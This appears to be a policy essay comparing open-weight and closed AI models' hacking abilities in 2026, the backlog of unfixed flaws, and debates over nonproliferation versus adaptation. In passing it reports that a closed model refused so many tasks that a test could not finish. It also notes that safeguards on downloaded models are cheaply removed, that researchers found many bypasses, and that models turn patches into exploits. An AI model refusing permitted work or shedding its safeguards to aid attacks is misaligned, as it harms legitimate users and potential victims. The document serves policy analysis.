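The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, used different tests and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall.

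GLM-5.2 was still well behind Mythos Preview. ExploitBench measures how far models get towards a full exploit of each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard security puzzles, they scored 65.6 and 39.3 percent.

CAISI's scale works like Elo ratings, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Mythos Preview's odds on the puzzles were 0.656/0.344, or 1.91, and GLM-5.2's were 0.393/0.607, or 0.65. The ratio is 2.95, so the difference on this one test is

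400 × log10(2.95) ≈ 188 points.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that open models were already close enough to make restricting Mythos pointless. Uren wrote it the same week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. CAISI's scores suggest that his claim was premature, at least for writing exploits.

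Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 did not close the gap either. In late July the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

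The Decoder, a news site, suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. The institutes had switched off such filters on the US models, revealing abilities that ordinary customers could hardly reach. The distillation explanation is plausible, but it assumes that Moonshot relied on Claude's outputs. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot spent less effort training Kimi K3 to write exploits.

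If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, leading closed models would have been due to reach its level around November 2026. Open models following four to seven months behind them would get there between about March and June 2027.

On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it unusual for a company to explain in a launch post how it had measured and deliberately cut its model's ability to write working exploits. Moonshot released the model's parameters on 4 November.

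Despite the reduction, the model did well in AISI's next test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. They performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest network. AISI said Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, and concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and a downloadable model of similar skill on these networks followed 148 days later.

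AISI's result concerns Mythos 5, so it does not directly date a match for Mythos Preview, the April model. On CyScenarioBench, a private test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2 percent. A model that equals Mythos 5 at long attacks therefore probably equals Mythos Preview too, which would make the lag at most 211 days, or about seven months. That is shorter than the trend suggested. But Mythos Preview stood out most at writing exploits, a skill Moonshot says it reduced in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that model may still be behind there.

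| Source | Open model | Closed model it matched | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | Not given | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 6 to 7 |
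| AISI, December 2026, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 5 |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking task that models can complete, put the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Its results depend heavily on the token budget. When GPT-5.3-Codex's budget was raised from two million tokens to ten million, the tasks it could complete went from about 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5 hours. Two laboratories testing the same model with different budgets could therefore easily disagree about the gap by several months.

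### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found flaws quickly. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Dataconomy (2026) reported that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them.

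The backlog then grew. By 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, or about 1,000 a month, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if Anthropic found no more. That is several times as long as any recent estimate of the gap between open and closed models.

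It did find more. VulnCheck, a security company, tracks the public ledger where Anthropic records these flaws. By its counts, the number of repairs changed little between September and November.

| Status | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

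VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses these numbers to criticise the program. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them. This could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders learned of them first.

The ledger covers only part of Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, but not what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. He thinks VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. The 217 repairs are 0.6 percent of everything the model flagged, but 3 percent of the flaws in the ledger.

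Anthropic's later count is higher. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed repairs for 629, or 12 percent. Developers may have repaired many flaws in November, or the ledger may lag behind the repairs. Either way, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects had no confirmed repair almost eight months after the announcement, by which time anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The figure in the article's title refers to issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

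Anthropic responded to the backlog in October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the work of checking onto those maintainers, and notes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being real security flaws. A free scan may still be better than none for small projects, which could not otherwise afford one. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts welcomed faster discovery but still saw repair as the bottleneck.

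A security fix does not protect people until they install it. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and they can do that without access to a restricted model.

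Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for high- and critical-severity flaws, which presumably means developers will have 30 days before the details become public. The deadline may push developers to fix flaws sooner, but it could also endanger projects that cannot fix them in time, since attackers would then have both the details and a capable model to download.

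## What the record implies for keeping dangerous AI from spreading

A downloadable model matched Mythos 5 on simulated attacks before most of the flaws reported to open-source projects were confirmed fixed. Governments can respond to this short lag by trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, or by using the time to prepare for them. Most people who work on the problem want some of both, but they disagree about how much to rely on each.

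### The case for nonproliferation

The most detailed case for control is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could help someone engineer a disease or disable a power grid away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect rival great powers, the United States and China, to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorist groups are harder to deter, so they propose limiting what those groups can do, as governments have long done by restricting enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

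Hendrycks and colleagues' plan starts with AI chips. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and the buyer would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations and that chips declared obsolete were out of use. A chip could also estimate its position by timing signals from several known places. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could shut down if it was in a prohibited country. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that smugglers would defeat some of these on-chip features, and see them as a supplement to inspections.

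Companies would also have to protect their models' parameters, since a thief gets the model's abilities without paying for the training. The recommended security would stop well-funded terrorists and employees with ideological reasons to leak, but not the best foreign intelligence services. Defending against those services could take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most US AI companies. The paper also proposes an international ban on releasing open-weight models that are as capable as an expert virologist.

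For models that the public uses through a company's service, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities. A verified virologist could then get answers that an anonymous user could not. They also recommend mandatory government tests and making developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause serious harm.

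The plan depends heavily on compute being hard to get. Its main evidence is a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. The correlation is good evidence that compute matters, but not that a particular ability will always need the same amount of it.

### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases her reply on the falling cost of existing abilities. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she disagrees that keeping the technology from spreading is the only answer.

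Toner distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government may want to know how close companies are to AI that can do most human work. Training the best model costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it, and they are easy to find. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. Because of the access effect, more and more people can afford a system at that level. Policies to prevent misuse have a fixed-capability target, since a model that can help make smallpox is just as dangerous when it is five years old.

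She compares this to a world in which engineers keep finding ways to build a nuclear weapon from smaller amounts of less enriched uranium. At first, governments could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner notes that AI often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years.

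Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and a government licenses every training run of that size. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, about 5 × 10^24 operations will be enough after three years and 7 × 10^23 after five. To keep covering the same ability, the government must lower its threshold about twentyfold in three years, while each operation also gets cheaper. The number of developers needing licences could grow quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 56 models from 29 organisations that had used more training compute than GPT-3 four years after OpenAI announced it.

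Despite this distinction, the tools that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could be useful. Toner thinks export controls cannot stop someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, but could limit how many countries or companies can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also thinks location checks and similar features might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement about advanced AI.

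### Using the delay to prepare

Toner wants governments to treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". It starts when they know what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when the ability is widely available. During that time, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, put the best models into defensive software, or stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

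A government can lengthen the buffer by making it start earlier or end later. Better forecasts, such as trials of how much a model helps people attempt dangerous laboratory work, make it start earlier. Temporary limits on access, which Toner supports, make it end later. For Claude Mythos Preview, the buffer for long attacks was at most 211 days if it began with Anthropic's announcement, but would have been about 250 days if defenders had known as soon as Anthropic's employees began using the model.

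She concedes that this may not be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic about society's chances. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Her argument does not cover the danger of people losing control of AI itself. Societies have experience with technologies that give bad actors more power, but none with machines more capable than people.

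Bernardi and colleagues give a more systematic account of how to prepare. They trace harm through five stages:

1. a developer builds a system;
2. other people gain access to it;
3. someone uses it in a harmful way;
4. that use does some initial harm;
5. the harm leads to wider damage.

Controls on AI models act before the first two stages, and adaptation acts before the last three. For example, criminals might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a theft by keeping false documents on its servers, so that a buyer cannot tell which are real.

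These measures help no matter which model the criminals used, whereas safeguards inside a model can fail. Bernardi and colleagues note that users can cheaply remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and that some developers leave them out. Security can fail too, as when Meta's LLaMA leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. Adaptation also doesn't require stripping models of useful knowledge, such as the knowledge of viruses that helps medical students and vaccine researchers.

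The weakness of adaptation is that it often depends on learning from harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite the long fall in pedestrian collisions in Britain, which speed limits and road-safety campaigns helped bring about. Societies could learn slowly because no single crash was a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone learned from it, which is the best reason to delay the spread of AI's biological abilities, even briefly.

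### The cost of strict control

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers linked to Princeton University, call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

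Kapoor and Narayanan think strict AI nonproliferation would have all of these features and would have to keep expanding. Nuclear controls were very expensive but enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To contain an ability, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to closed ones, probably through licences. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of such measures to say where they would stop.

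Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison has limits, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a tool that writes exploits can attack other people. A closer precedent is the automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. They have long been free to download, and defenders use them routinely.

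Kapoor and Narayanan accept some measures, including export controls on chips, which they consider modest, and voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders time. They warn that relying mainly on nonproliferation would be brittle, since one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed. They also admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, none of which the US government handles well, while the president can act alone to restrict a company. Resilience requires little of AI companies, but hospitals, utilities and volunteer programmers would have to do much of the work.

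### Whether past showcases are a guide

Some changes since companies first showed off game-playing machines should slow copying, including the much higher cost of training. Computing the basic strategy for Pluribus cost $144, and two students rebuilt GPT-2 with $50,000 of donated computing, while Anthropic now spends billions of dollars on computing every quarter. In the most relevant case, GPT-3, the cost kept universities and volunteers out for at least two years but did not stop DeepMind from building a better model in seven months. High costs therefore reduce the number of groups that can copy an ability more than they delay the first copy.

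Developers also disclose less than they used to. Most of the reproductions in the record began with a published method, so they are weak evidence about abilities whose developers publish only results. The o1 case is a better test because OpenAI hid the training method. DeepSeek still matched o1's mathematics scores in 130 days, but it had already developed a similar method of its own. Secrecy might delay others much longer if a company found something that nobody else was working on.

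The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, so only the recent cases are evidence of the controls' effect. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot still came within months of the leaders. They might have come closer with more chips, but there is no way to know. The controls also target large clusters, so they do little to stop people from running a model that someone else has trained.

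Running costs would do little to prevent a single attack. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack with either open model that AISI tested in July would cost less than $50. Attacking thousands of companies would cost much more. The largest models also do not fit on home computers, so most people would have to rent machines from companies that could check their identities.

Other changes should speed copying up. Well-funded companies now publish the parameters of strong models, and one such company is enough to give an ability to everyone. Facebook did this for Go in 2018 with ELF OpenGo, and DeepSeek did it for mathematical reasoning with R1. The clearest pattern in the record is that ordinary people usually got an ability when a rich organisation chose to release it. Controls on release might work better than the low cost of copying suggests, because few organisations can train a leading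 model. Moonshot, for instance, says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing the model.

Distillation gave small groups cheap reasoning models, but there is little evidence that it transfers dangerous skills. The filters on closed models may block that transfer.

The record barely helps predict the effect of AI-assisted research, because people did the work in the older cases and it is unclear how much AI contributed to the latest open models. The formula for the lag, T × log2(R), gives a rough idea of what could happen. If AI research assistants cut T, the time it takes costs to halve, from six months to three, a developer with a tenth of the pioneer's budget would wait ten months instead of twenty. The wait would shrink less if the leading companies kept their best AI research assistants to themselves.

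How quickly others match a capability also depends on how much they want it, and nobody rebuilt OpenAI Five. Hacking ability has plenty of buyers, so the showcases that were matched quickly are a better guide to how it will spread. Few people want to make a biological weapon, but low demand may not slow the spread of the ability to make one, because that ability can arise as a by-product of other work. Alibaba, for example, matched Watson without trying to. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect models built for biological research to gain weapons-related skills much as models built for programming learned to hack.

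Access to such a model would not be enough to make a weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. None of the showcases involved comparable hurdles, so the record can help estimate when a model's knowledge will spread, but not when someone will be able to use that knowledge to make a weapon.

### Whom a control might stop

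A rival state is the hardest actor to stop, because it can train its own models, support its companies or send spies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a superpower implausible. The record supports this view, since Chinese companies matched AlphaGo and o1 without any known theft of parameters. Restricting chips may still keep a rival from taking the lead at the frontier.

A company is much easier to control if the law can reach it. AlphaFold 3's licence kept drug companies from using the model, although they had a substitute within six months. US law could not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

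Criminal groups usually cannot train a leading model, so they need an account with a company that offers one or a model they can download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a comparison by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards in models from xAI and Google, but a company can block such methods once it learns of them. Nobody can do that for a model that a criminal has downloaded. Strict safeguards on closed models therefore protect against criminals mainly until a good enough open model appears.

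People without special skills depend most on tools that others have made easy to use. Withholding GPT-2, for example, mainly delayed hobbyists. Keeping a model behind a service with identity checks should delay unskilled people most, including the lone attackers Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. This protection ends when someone publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimates that home users can run such a model on a gaming card six to twelve months after the best models reach that level.

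Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, considers this group. One contributor, Kyle Chan, proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards so that criminals cannot switch to whichever country's models are less strict. He also suggests sharing information about attempted misuse and setting up a hotline in case an attacker makes an attack look as if it came from the other country. Michael O'Hanlon is less optimistic, because laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes nuclear sites easy to inspect.

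### How long defences take

Lags of a few months are useful only if defenders can do something in that time.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Open models match closed models at hacking (AISI, July 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Median time to patch a known software flaw fully | 43 days |
| One attacker's time from disclosure of a flaw to a working exploit | 9 hours |
| Wait before defenders benefit from AI, according to experts | 2 to 3 years |
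| Time since the first US guidance on screening DNA orders | 16 years |

The patching figure comes from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median rose from 32 days a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted hacking, so the delays are an older problem.

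A 43-day delay fits easily into a four-month lag, but half of all patches take longer, and the 43 days are counted only from when there is something to patch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest a few weeks' head start might have been enough for companies that control their own software, such as Mozilla. That is too optimistic for volunteer projects, given the backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software.

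Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw and exploit it before users install the fix. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a security firm that saw an attacker build a working exploit within nine hours of a critical flaw's disclosure and aim it at government customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that Anthropic's researchers found one person could turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The lag between open and closed models gives little protection, since today's models are already good enough to build such exploits.

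Biological defences take much longer. One of the simplest is for companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. The US government first recommended this in 2010 and later made it a condition of federal research funding. A presidential order in mid-2025 reversed that requirement, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would order the Commerce Department to write new rules. In June, scientists and former White House officials were still asking for mandatory screening, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

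This history is a problem for Toner's position as well as her opponents'. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of that ability. She had named screening rules as one thing to strengthen, but the government withdrew its screening requirement soon afterwards. A buffer can therefore pass without preparation, and an extra six months would not have helped much.

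### Export rules and security for weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and the parameters of some closed models. It excluded published parameters, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. The exclusion was practical, because a government cannot license the export of a file already on the internet, but it left out the models that criminals can use most freely. The Trump administration promised a replacement. *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed options such as a stricter worldwide licensing system or controls aimed at places where smuggling is common.

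On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to AI models offered over the internet. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The episode shows that a government can quickly force the withdrawal of a closed model, but that many legitimate users can lose access as a result.

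Officials have less power over foreign open models. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as Lawfare reported, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Sanctions could discourage American companies from offering Chinese models to customers, but they would not remove copies already downloaded, and criminals would be unlikely to obey them.

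Better protection for model parameters is easier to justify, because it burdens few people besides the companies themselves. It would block one quick route to a new ability, but none of the main reproductions since 1997 is known to have depended on stolen parameters. Better security would therefore keep rivals from matching a model immediately by stealing it, but it would not slow those who train their own.

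### Voluntary reviews and open-weight models

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) created a voluntary review of new models. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to set the level of hacking ability at which a model qualifies. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Much of the rest concerns adaptation, including a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

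Critics doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a wide release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls makes refusal unrealistic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different political position. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework for the review, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not check which models the review covered or what standard they had to meet.

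Press reports suggest that the White House's AI review does not cover open-weight models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking ability need to go through the review, although officials might include open models later if there were a breakthrough in them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

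Exempting open models makes sense if the aim is to examine the most advanced systems, since open models usually trail them by months. But hacking ability becomes dangerous at a certain level, even if other models are more advanced. An open model that reaches the level that alarmed officials in April is more dangerous than the closed model was, because its developer cannot withdraw it or block people who misuse it. Removing the exemption would solve only part of the problem, because the strongest open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, come from China.

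Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks too. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open models now, on the assumption that users will remove any safeguards. They worry that without such tests, national security agencies will persuade political leaders in the next crisis that a ban is the only choice. Testing would not stop foreign releases, but AISI's work on Chinese models shows that defenders can learn from it how much time they have left.

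### Keeping the strongest models internal

Companies could also keep their most dangerous models for their own use. This would end distillation of those models through customer accounts and give rivals less evidence of what is possible. Such evidence helped GPT-3's imitators more than any technical detail did. Toner counts companies' existing habit of keeping their newest models private for a while as a useful source of delay.

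The disadvantage is that defenders outside the company would also lose access, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Rivals would keep working on similar methods, so the buffer could run out before the public knew it had started. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally, which a review tied to release would miss. They also warn that executives may hesitate to report a dangerous ability if doing so invites sudden and arbitrary restrictions, and the government would then lose time it could have spent on vaccines, protective equipment and screening.
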